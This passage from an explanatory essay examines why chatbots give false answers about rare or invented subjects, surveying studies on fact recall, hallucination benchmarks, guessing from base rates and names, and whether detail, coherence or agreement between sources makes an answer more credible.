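Some false answers draw on real information about the subject, as when a model asked for the mother of Afonso II named his wife. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated these errors from unrelated ones in Llama 3 8B and found that they mostly concerned popular subjects. For the subjects with the fewest page views, they made up as little as 1% of answers, and correct answers made up 5%. A wrong answer about an obscure person is therefore less likely to contain a useful clue than one about a well-known person.

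Models might also favor whatever appears most often in their training text. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models throughout training on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early on, the models tended to pick the country mentioned more often in the training text, in this case France. In the small models that the researchers trained themselves, this bias shrank with further training but never disappeared.

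More capable models do not seem to make many of their mistakes by preferring famous names. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested recent models on questions with two scientists as candidate answers. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. In one setting, Claude's error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% otherwise. Perhaps a model that knows a lot about a famous scientist can more easily rule them out.

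### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Researchers usually assumed that a model fails on rare facts because it never learned them or had no room to store them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this by checking separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce the fact when asked. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded more than 4 million responses from 13 models.

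To check whether a model had stored a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the Wikipedia article up to the point where the fact appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had eight attempts to continue the text and eight to answer a question about what came next. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable attempts at either task were correct.

They then asked about the fact without the article. Two questions followed the order of the original text, such as where the band Oasis played their first gig. Two others reversed it, such as which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as known only if the model passed all four questions, again by answering each correctly in more than half of its attempts.

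The most capable models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking (generating intermediate text before answering), they still failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts. The next table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages. The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

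| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |
| All facts both encoded and recalled without thinking | 84.2% | 59.8% |

The last row shows a gap of about 24 percentage points between popular and rare pages. If the model had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, the figure for rare pages would rise only from 59.8% to 63.0%, so nearly all of the gap comes from recall.

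Thinking helps most where recall is weakest. In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not directly know. According to a chart caption in the paper, it recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts they had not encoded, though the main text gives 5% to 20%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. The few unencoded facts that thinking recovered may have been educated guesses, or the storage test may have missed them.

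The models could also recognise answers they could not produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the text and 74% when they reversed it. But when the models only had to choose the correct answer from a list, most did no worse on the reversed questions.

In the mixture formula, g is the chance that an answer is grounded and r is the chance that a grounded answer is right. The theorems about missing facts suggest that g is low for rare subjects. But g may be high when a capable model is asked about a subject with a Wikipedia page, and r is then lower for rare subjects because the model often fails to use what it has learned. Asking the model to think first can correct many answers if it has stored the fact, but very few if it hasn't.

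#### Why these figures may be too favourable

The 63.3% figure means that 36.7% of facts about rare pages were not recalled, and a fact counts as not recalled if the model fails just one of the four questions. Someone who asks only one of them will therefore usually see errors in less than 36.7% of answers. The grades also leave out refusals and partly correct answers, which made up less than 5% of responses.

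Other features of the test favour the models. Calderon and colleagues used Google Search to discard facts whose questions had more than one answer or needed clarification, so the remaining facts were clear and easy to verify. Developers probably give Wikipedia special weight in training, and even its least visited pages cover subjects that somebody thought worth an article. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. An obscure botanist without a page would not be in the test, and a model may well have nothing stored about such a person.

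The 100 words of context may also have helped models infer some facts they had not stored, although the selection process was meant to exclude guessable facts. The older explanation remains largely correct for small models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

### Subjects that do not exist

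Subjects that do not exist are the extreme case of thin training data. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models with a collection of 62,411 invented concepts.

The invented concepts recombine parts of real ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", whose new word combines "enteric" and "macromolecule". Names of events and other entities combine common patterns with rarer words, such as the "Battle for Wagner" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The results cover medicine, science, law, festivals, elections, accidents and other fields.

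Some of these combinations turned out to exist. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four capitalization patterns, in Dolma, a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. They discarded 31,001 of the 109,573 combinations because the exact phrase appeared at least once. They then had a model with Google Search look up 2,260 of the rest, and it flagged 4.6% as existing. Excluding these changed no hallucination rate by more than about one percentage point.

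Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with one another. An answer counted as a hallucination if it treated the concept as real without enough doubt. The hallucination rate here therefore measures how often a model answers instead of expressing enough doubt. Those answers need no separate check for errors, because anything specific that a model states about a nonexistent thing is false.

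#### Asking whether something exists

The rate depends heavily on the question. Some questions asked whether the concept exists, while others presupposed that it does by asking what it means, when it first appeared or where it came from. These are the rates for invented terms:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
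| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only about one in 16 invented terms as real when asked directly whether they existed, but it explained two in five when asked what they meant. It must therefore have explained many terms that it would not have confirmed were real. People who see an unfamiliar term usually ask what it means, which is the riskier question. A reader who doubts an explanation can ask in a new conversation whether the term exists.

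Part of the difference may come from the terms themselves. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has interpreted it sensibly, even if nobody has ever used the phrase. An invented date or place can't be defended this way. Gemini 3.6 Flash invented dates and places less often than meanings, but its rates were still far above zero, and GPT-OSS invented places even more often than meanings.

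Larger models did not reliably hallucinate less. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 explained 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucinations generally became rarer as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then more common at 32 billion. A larger model has learned more real terms, but this alone does not make it more likely to reject invented ones.

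Models also gave more false answers about invented concepts that looked more realistic. The correlation was only about 0.2, but it appeared in all seven models that Jung and Gonen examined for this. A plausible question can thus help produce a plausible answer even when its subject doesn't exist.

Jung and Gonen inspected 64 responses that counted as declining to answer and found false or invented claims in 17% of them. For example, when asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B said it was not a widely known incident, but then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. Jung and Gonen marked this as a hallucination.

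#### From invented subjects to rare ones

People ask about rare things more often than about things that researchers have made up. Jung and Gonen therefore also tested real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones that appeared at least 500 times. They compared how often eight models abstained on four kinds of question and two kinds of concept. Across these 64 combinations, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare ones, but at only 0.31 with the rate on common ones.

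When the models declined to answer, they expressed uncertainty or suggested alternatives in about the same proportions for invented concepts as for rare ones. For common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed and explained that the question did not apply to it, for example because it had no particular date.

A model that readily describes invented terms is therefore also likely to answer questions about rare real ones. But the correlation is only about how often models answer. A rare real term has a correct description, which the model may have learned, so a smaller share of answers will be false than for invented terms. How much smaller depends on what the model knows, which abstention rates don't measure. Some models also abstain often whatever the subject. Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models were among the best at rejecting invented concepts, but they also tended to decline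 more questions about common ones.

Web search can help prevent false answers. Jung and Gonen noticed that the current versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which can search before answering, often declined to describe invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing. They give no figures. They also expect search to help less with rare real terms, because a few results may prompt an answer without making it correct. In languages with fewer web pages, a search may find nothing even about a real subject. Some hospitals and government bodies cannot let a model search the web, for privacy or security reasons.

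### Less common languages and specialist fields

Training data can be scarce for a whole language. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in Danish and Icelandic than in English and German, with Icelandic the highest. Part of the difference may come from the measurement. A classifier marked hallucinations token by token, and models tend to split words of less common languages into more tokens, which gives the classifier more chances to mark something as false.

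*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on other kinds of rare knowledge. It reports that models perform much worse in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi. In law, models can do well on standard bar exam questions but often hallucinate about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. The survey also describes a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs. That figure counts missed diagnoses rather than false statements about diseases, so it is not an error rate for medical answers.

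Further training on a specialist field does not reliably make a model hallucinate less. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma hallucinated in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. But BioMistral hallucinated more often than the general Mistral model (76% against 67%), and on invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM hallucinated much more often than the same Mistral model (90% against 64%). Specialist training may teach a model to write in the language of a field without teaching it which terms the field contains.

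Some studies find little connection between rarity and error. *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (2025) asked models about scientific papers in nine languages and found that linguistic features, such as the type of question, explained hallucination rates better than the papers' citation counts. But citation counts may not show how rare a detail is, since a paper with many citations may still contain details that nobody repeats.

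Models don't always invent more answers about rare subjects than common ones. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) had models match medical terms to their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of medical concepts. Models invented codes for common conditions almost as often as for rare ones, and the correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was only −0.04.

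The frequencies in this study came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. They measure how often doctors mention a condition, but not how often the condition's code appears next to its name in training text. A common illness may appear many thousands of times in a model's training text, but its code only rarely. The result therefore fits Gottesman and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends most on how often the subject and the answer appear together.

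## When can a guess without knowledge of the subject beat chance?

A model can often guess correctly without having learned anything about the subject when a question has only a few possible answers, or when one answer is much more common than the rest. Sometimes it can pick the right answer without seeing the question. By contrast, a made-up birthday or medical code is almost always wrong because many others would fit equally well.

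### An exam without the questions

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave language models the answer options from an exam for Ukrainian judges without the questions. Each question has four options, so a random pick would be right 25% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 picked the right option for 51.5% of 8,128 questions. Ovcharov had already removed the questions that another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could often answer from the options alone.

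One question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to "perform minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong ones is to "perform various everyday transactions". Ukraine's Civil Code uses "minor", while "various" is not legal language, so someone who knows the law could choose between them without seeing the question. Simpler methods do much worse. On the full exam, always choosing A scores 28.9% and choosing the longest option scores 27.8%. Searching Ukrainian legislation for the wording of each option scores 12.8%, because it seldom singles out one option. Ovcharov concludes that the options leak the answer through their plausibility rather than by quoting legislation.

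Other tests have the same weakness. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the options from three sets of questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the model did better than it would have by always giving the most common answer. The models could sometimes work out the question from the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy without the image or the question on MMMU Pro, a test about images with ten options per question.

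These results are the best argument that plausibility can be evidence of truth. A random pick from four options has odds of 1 to 3 of being right. GPT-5.6's picks had slightly better than even odds, so an option's odds rose by a factor of about 3.2 when the model chose it. In the earlier example, the fit of a chatbot's own answer raised the odds by a factor of only 1.04.

Plausibility is better evidence of truth in the exam than in a chatbot's answer because people wrote the exam's wrong options, and many of these name the wrong authority or a deadline that appears in no statute. A chatbot's false answers come from a model that tends to produce plausible text, so a reader will find much less in them to object to. GPT-5.6 saw the options without the question, but it may still have known something about the subject, since telling "minor" from "various" takes some knowledge of Ukrainian law.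 In LEXam, another set of law exams, the options Ovcharov tested are references such as "i and iii", which have no legal content, and models that saw only those options did no better than chance.

### The hit rate of a guess

Now suppose that a model has learned nothing about a particular case and knows only what kind of case it is. Let p(x) be the share of such cases in which answer x is true, and q(x) the probability that the model gives answer x. The model's choice cannot depend on the truth about this case, so the probability that it gives x and that x is true is q(x) × p(x). Adding this up over all possible answers gives the hit rate, which is the c in the mixture formula:

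c = Σ q(x) p(x)

For birthdays, p(x) is 1/365 for every date. The values of q(x) add up to 1, so c is 1/365 however the model guesses, even if its answer is always "1 January".

How one guesses matters when some answers are more common than others. Suppose a question has four possible answers, which are correct in 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of cases.

| Way of guessing | Calculation | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
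| Always the most common answer | 1 × 0.6 | 60% |
| In proportion to how common each answer is | 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² | 42% |
| Each answer equally often | 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) | 25% |
| Always one of the rarest answers | 1 × 0.1 | 10% |

The hit rate is an average of the shares p(x), weighted by how often the model gives each answer, so it can't exceed the largest share, which is 60% here. Pretraining encourages a model to assign probabilities in proportion to these shares. Software that picks words according to those probabilities would therefore get about 42%, while software that always takes the most probable word would get 60%.

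On the Ukrainian exam, Llama 3.1 8B chose A for 92% of the questions when it saw only the options, and it scored 29.2%. That is above the 25% expected from chance, but the habit of choosing A would by itself have scored 28.7%, because A is right more often than the other letters.

The hit rate is an average over all of a model's guesses. A reader who has received one particular answer should instead use the share of cases in which that answer is true. Suppose a model gives each answer as often as it is true, and its overall hit rate is 42%. If it gives an answer that is true in 20% of cases, the chance that it is right is 20%. As with an ungrounded birthday, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader who already knows the base rate learns nothing new from the guess.

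A model's guess may still be useful to a reader who doesn't know the base rate. If a model answers that an obscure village has a church, the model may have learned that most villages in the region have one, even if it has learned nothing about this village. The answer is then useful information about the region.

Clues in the question can also narrow down the kind of case. Suppose half the people on a list are South Korean citizens and half are French. A guess that ignores their names will be right 50% of the time. If 90% of those with Korean-sounding names are South Korean and 90% of those with French-sounding names are French, an educated guess based on the name will be right 90% of the time.

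### Recall or educated guess?

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or guessed. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where Lindgren was born, or only that people with Swedish-sounding names are usually born in Sweden.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, investigated this with BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in sentences. Some answers were much more common than others in LAMA, a widely used test of factual knowledge, so always giving the most common answer to each type of question would have been right 22% of the time, on average. The researchers built a second test with the same 41 types of question, but made the possible answers to each type equally common. The same strategy would have scored less than 2% on that test.

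BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% on the first test to 16.5% on the second, but its most frequent answers hardly changed. For each type of question, the top five made up 58% of its responses on the first test and 52% on the second, although the five most common correct answers on the second test covered only 8% of cases. BERT often gave a similar range of answers even when the researchers hid the person's name and left only "was born in". On the question of where people worked, BERT scored 40% with the wording "was born in" and only 11% with "used to work in", because the first wording happened to make it more likely to give answers that were common in the test.

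Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing". But 16.5% is far more than 2%, so the names must have helped BERT, either because it had learned something about the subjects or because the names contained clues.

#### Differences inside the model

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues built PRISM, collections of examples in which a model's answers probably have different origins. They gave each model several wordings of the same statement and looked at its three most probable completions. The examples in the table come from GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model.

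| Category | How the researchers chose examples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject, correct answer under at least five wordings, no detected shortcut | The music style Shibuya-kei was created in "Japan" |
| Educated guess ("heuristics recall") | Invented subject, same answer under at least five wordings, one detected shortcut | Hirashima Hideyoshi has citizenship of "Japan" |
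| Guesswork | Little-known subject, answer appears under only one wording | Sonar Kollektiv originated in "Russia" (in fact Berlin) |
| Ordinary text | The next word is not a fact | Nara also enjoyed success in "the" |

The model used several kinds of shortcut. Some names hint at an origin, as Hirashima Hideyoshi's sounds Japanese. For the invented Balo Windhair, the model answered "Canada", which was also among its most likely answers when "he" or "she" replaced the name. It completed "Olre Hellspirit was originally from" with "Hell", repeating part of the name.

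Saynova and colleagues then disrupted the model's internal representation of the subject and restored the original activity one point at a time to see which points brought back the answer. Exact recall depended most on the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. Earlier research had linked these layers to stored facts. Educated guesses showed no such peak, while guesswork depended more on late layers at the end of the sentence. A small classifier that used these measurements identified the right category 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

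Recall and guessing therefore seem to work differently inside the model, even when they produce the same word. But these were older models, and the researchers selected clear cases. They acknowledge that they could not detect every shortcut. Shibuya-kei may be a case they missed, because the name sounds Japanese and they had no filter for name clues about things other than people.

#### Guessing despite knowing

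A model may also guess when it has learned the relevant facts. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each river. The models would have been right more often if they had compared their own figures.

The models' direct answers partly followed the fame of the two items, their association with words such as "longest", and their order in the question. Fame is a reasonable basis for a guess, since people remember Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain. To separate guessing by fame from knowledge, the researchers also selected pairs in which the more famous item was larger exactly half the time. The models were still about 10% to 25% more likely to be right when the more famous item was larger.

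The order of the items had a stronger effect, although it is unrelated to which item is larger. The smallest Qwen3 model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Larger models relied more on their own figures, especially when those figures were accurate. Allowing the Qwen3 models to reason before answering raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points.

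### What a name gives away

Guesses based on names can be much better than chance. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini thousands of names and asked it to choose from 99 nationalities. The model was right 76% of the time. No nationality accounted for more than about 1% of the names, so a guess that ignored the name would have been right about 1% of the time. The study did not check whether the model had learned about the people themselves, so some of its answers may have been recall.

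In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) asked 303 ordinary adults in the European Union to enter their names in a tool that used GPT-4o to predict personal details. GPT-4o was right about sex or gender 94% of the time, native language 78% and eye colour 74%. Across all the details that people chose to test, average accuracy was 45%. It was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for those who did not.

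The researchers point out that no one can tell from the output alone whether an answer came from memory, inference or base-rate guessing. They doubt that GPT-4o was only giving the most common answers, because it also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. But the tool's prompts included the first two letters of the correct answer, mixed with 20 random pairs of letters. This may have made the right answer easier to guess.

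A model's default guess can differ from the most common answer. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested eight models on 100 invented names and 100 famous people. When predicting how many victims a person had, the models answered "0" about 80% of the time, a safe guess for almost anyone. But for handedness, many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous", although most people are right-handed. Perhaps texts seldom mention that someone is right-handed, so the training data underrepresents right-handedness. A guess based on how often people write about something can do worse than chance if they mostly write about exceptions.

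Even a guess that follows the right base rate may be useless for the question at hand. *NameBERT* (2026) examined GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 questions that asked for a person's name. The model got 34% right. The names in its wrong answers were realistic as a group, with largely the same mix of national and ethnic origins as the correct names.

### When the case is unusual

If an answer is true of 60% of people, a model that always gives it will be right about those people and wrong about the other 40%. Asking again will not correct the errors, because the model guesses from what is typical and the other 40% are not typical.

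In Inoshita's examples, GPT-4.1-mini classified a Kenyan named Santokh Singh Matharu as Indian, a Cameroonian named Francis Zé as French, and Jordan Williams, who is Welsh, as American. It also often mistook Uruguayans for Argentines and Jamaicans for Americans. These are reasonable inferences from the names, but they would be wrong about the same people every time. When the model got the nationality wrong, it still got the region right in 43% of cases, so naming only the region would have been safer.

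The hit rate also falls when people mainly ask about unusual cases. Suppose that 90 of 100 villages have a church, and that people are ten times as likely to ask about a village without one, perhaps because the missing church puzzles them. They will then ask 100 questions about villages without a church for every 90 about villages with one. A model that always answers that the village has a church would be right for 90% of the villages but only about 47% of the questions.

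The base rate that matters is the one among the cases people ask about. For example, a doctor may consult a chatbot because the most common diagnosis for a patient's symptoms has already proved wrong. That diagnosis is then a poor guess, however well it fits the symptoms, but the model cannot allow for this if the doctor doesn't mention it.

### True answers that nobody had written down

A model can sometimes derive a true answer that was missing from its training text, as when it compares 17 and 124,398, so such an answer need not be a guess. Some of the unencoded facts that models recovered by thinking may have been simple derivations, and mathematics provides much more striking examples.

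In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with a search for proofs, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The problems were new, so no training text could have contained their solutions. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models have since become able to solve important open problems in mathematics. An answer can therefore be true even if it was not in the training text. The theorems about missing facts do not rule this out, because they assume that no pattern connects the known facts to the unknown ones, and in mathematics a proof connects them.

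AlphaProof's answers could have fitted the questions and still been false. One problem asked for all real numbers with a certain property. The right answer was the even integers, but "all integers" would have fitted the question equally well. Even a long and convincing argument would have been weak evidence by itself, because models can also write convincing arguments for false claims.

The evidence came from the proofs and their verification. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A false proof would almost certainly fail this check, so passing it is very strong evidence that the proof is correct. Most questions that people ask chatbots, such as the date of a stranger's birthday, can't be checked this way.

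#### Forecasts

Forecasting lies between guessing and proof. No training text can record an event that has not happened, but polls, prices and similar past events can be evidence that some outcomes are more likely than others. A good forecaster starts with a base rate and adjusts it using information about the case.

A forecaster's hit rate means little without a comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if every question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasting tournaments therefore compare forecasters on the same questions. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the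 professionals had led by 20 points.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found a similar result on another test, where the human competitors are people with exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville had doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with the best people, but now thinks they can reason through such questions like skilled forecasters. (De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company.)

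ForecastBench also shows how much a prediction's value depends on what its reader already knows. For some questions, it gives forecasters the current price on a prediction market, which serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough finished questions had done worse than that price. None had beaten it after a correction for the number of forecasters tested. These forecasts would have added little for someone who already had the price, but they could have been very useful to someone without it.

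## Do detail, coherence or repeated agreement make an answer more credible?

When asked for an obscure botanist's birthday, a chatbot may add a birthplace and a university that fit the date, and it may give the same date when asked again. We usually find a human witness more believable when their account is detailed, coherent and consistent each time they give it. How much these qualities support a model's answer depends on how often the model would produce them without having learned anything about the botanist.

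### Detail

Adding a detail to a statement can never make it more probable. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

For example, every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so nobody can be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often break this rule when the detail fits. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They described Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who is single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. When they asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second answer.

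The students seem to have judged probability by resemblance. In another version, some people ranked eight statements about Linda by how well she matched them, and others ranked them by probability. The two groups' average ranks correlated at 0.98. Expertise did not help much. When doctors ranked a patient's possible symptoms by probability, 91% on average put an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

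The main criticism is that people might take "bank teller", when it appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case the popular answer is not a mistake. To make that reading less likely, Tversky and Kahneman had 119 other students rate the probability of each statement on a scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the simpler statement said that Linda is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, 57% still made the mistake.

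Other psychologists argue that people reasonably take "probable" to mean something other than mathematical probability. But 56% of students still preferred the feminist bank teller when asked to place a bet, which avoids the word. The error is less common among graduate students with training in statistics, 36% of whom made it, and when questions ask about numbers of people instead of probabilities. *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2009) also reports significantly fewer errors when participants were offered mild incentives. The size of the effect therefore depends on the wording and the stakes, but a fitting detail can mislead people even when the question is hard to misread.

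#### What extra detail does to a guess

Suppose a model that has learned nothing about a botanist says she was born on 10 September, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It adds that she was born in Cardiff, as one in 20 such botanists were, and studied in Edinburgh, as one in 10 did. If the three details are unrelated, the whole answer has a 1 in 73,000 chance of being true. The date is as likely to be right as before, but a reader who believes the whole answer will almost certainly believe something false. The longer answer also fits the question better, because it reads like an entry in a biographical dictionary.

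Some details follow from what the model has already written, so they do not lower the probability that the answer is true. The description of pickleball that followed the guess about Michael Batkin's sport is an example, but it did not support the guess either.

#### When detail is evidence

A detail supports an answer if an informed source is much more likely to supply it than an uninformed one. Suppose the reader owns an unpublished letter about the botanist's garden in Swansea, and the model mentions the garden without being given a hint. If a grounded model would mention it 20% of the time and an ungrounded one 0.1% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 200. A reader who first gave the model a 10% chance of being grounded should raise that to about 96%.

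This works because the reader can check the garden. A reader who knew nothing about it would observe only that the model mentioned some garden, which a fluent model could easily do without any information about the botanist. The check is still limited, because a model that has learned about the garden has learned something about the botanist, but perhaps not her birthday.

### Coherence

A set of statements is coherent if the statements support one another. The philosopher C. I. Lewis defined this to mean that each statement becomes more probable if the others are true. Some philosophers, called coherentists, hold that coherence is what justifies our beliefs. One objection is that a story can be coherent without being true, and many incompatible stories can be equally coherent.

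Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a story more coherent can make it less probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* illustrates their argument with an example. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These statements fit together poorly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. The three statements are more coherent than the first two, but by the conjunction rule they are less likely to all be true.

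Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied that this leaves out the evidence of the reports. Once we take into account that Jane, Carl and Rick said these things, the larger set can be more probable. This reply is much weaker if one model wrote all three sentences. After writing about a bird that cannot fly, a model might well add "penguin" even if it had no information about Tweety.

A contradiction in an answer is more informative than coherence, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. Likewise, a poor fit is more informative than a good one.

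#### Witnesses who agree

Lewis's example was a group of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may be only slight evidence, but their agreement can make the story highly probable, because a false witness could have told so many other stories. Lewis added that each report must have some credibility of its own. In 1985, Laurence BonJour rejected this condition, arguing that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report has any credibility of its own.

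Michael Huemer argued against BonJour in 1997, and Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The proof needs two assumptions. Let A be the claim and E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ the reports that A is true.

- No report is evidence by itself. Each one is as likely if A is true as if A is false, so P(Eᵢ | A) = P(Eᵢ | not A).
- The reports are independent. Once we fix whether A is true, one witness's report does not make another's more or less likely.

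Independence lets us multiply the likelihood ratios of the reports:

odds after = odds before × P(E₁ | A)/P(E₁ | not A) × … × P(Eₙ | A)/P(Eₙ | not A)

By the first assumption, every ratio is 1, so the reports don't change the odds, no matter how many witnesses agree.

#### Two sources for one birthday

Suppose two independent sources are each right about 30% of birthdays, and their errors are spread evenly over the other 364 dates. Each source gives "10 September" with probability 0.3 if that is the birthday and 0.7/364 if it is not, so one source's answer has a likelihood ratio of 156.

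Before any report, the odds that the birthday is 10 September are 1 to 364. One report of that date raises them to 156 to 364, a probability of 30%, as with Laplace's single witness. If the second source also gives 10 September, the odds are multiplied by 156 again, to about 67 to 1, or 98.5%. The two sources would agree on only about 9% of birthdays, but they would almost always be right when they did.

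If both sources guess at random, each says "10 September" with probability 1/365 whatever the real birthday is, so both ratios are 1 and the probability that the birthday is 10 September stays at 1/365. The next table extends the calculation to a third source and to sources that are right only 5% of the time.

| How often each source is right | One report | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
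| 30% | 30% | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 5% | 5% | 50.2% | 95.1% |
| 1 in 365 (pure guessing) | 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |

The middle row helps explain why BonJour's view is attractive. Nobody would believe a source that is wrong 19 times in 20, yet three such sources make a strong case if they agree. Each report seems worthless, but even alone it is evidence for the date. William Roche has suggested that BonJour meant only that a single report leaves the claim no more likely than not. The proof does not apply to such reports if they still raise the claim's probability.

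Lewis saw that the gain also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* considers a crime with ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses are each right 30% of the time and both name Smith, the chance that Smith is guilty is only 62%, because two mistaken witnesses can easily name the same innocent person.

#### Replies to the proof

Huemer later changed his mind about his own argument. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he explains that coherentists need not accept this definition of independence, because a weaker condition can rule out witnesses who copy each other. He also proposes a different definition of no credibility, under which a single report has none if it leaves the claim's probability unchanged when the other witness does not confirm it.

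With these definitions, two useless reports can become useful together. But the first report then has some value before anyone hears from the second witness. It raises the probability if the second witness agrees and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so it raises the probability on average. The revision therefore does not help someone who has two answers from random guessers.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Poston (2021) argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that these theorems prove BonJour's view false only within probability theory, and that a theory of coherence based on explanation need not share the problem. But a reader who wants to know how often answers like this one are true still needs probabilities.

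Other theorems show that coherence is an imperfect guide even when the witnesses are independent and partly reliable. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann constructed two sets of three statements in which the reliability of the witnesses determines which set is more probable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability, so no measure of coherence can always favour the more probable set. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005.

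Coherence can still be useful. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann say it raises our confidence, other things being equal, when the information comes from independent and partially reliable sources. Staffan Angere also found in computer simulations that higher coherence usually goes with higher probability. But a reader of a chatbot's answer first has to know whether there are several independent sources, and whether any of them has information about the subject.

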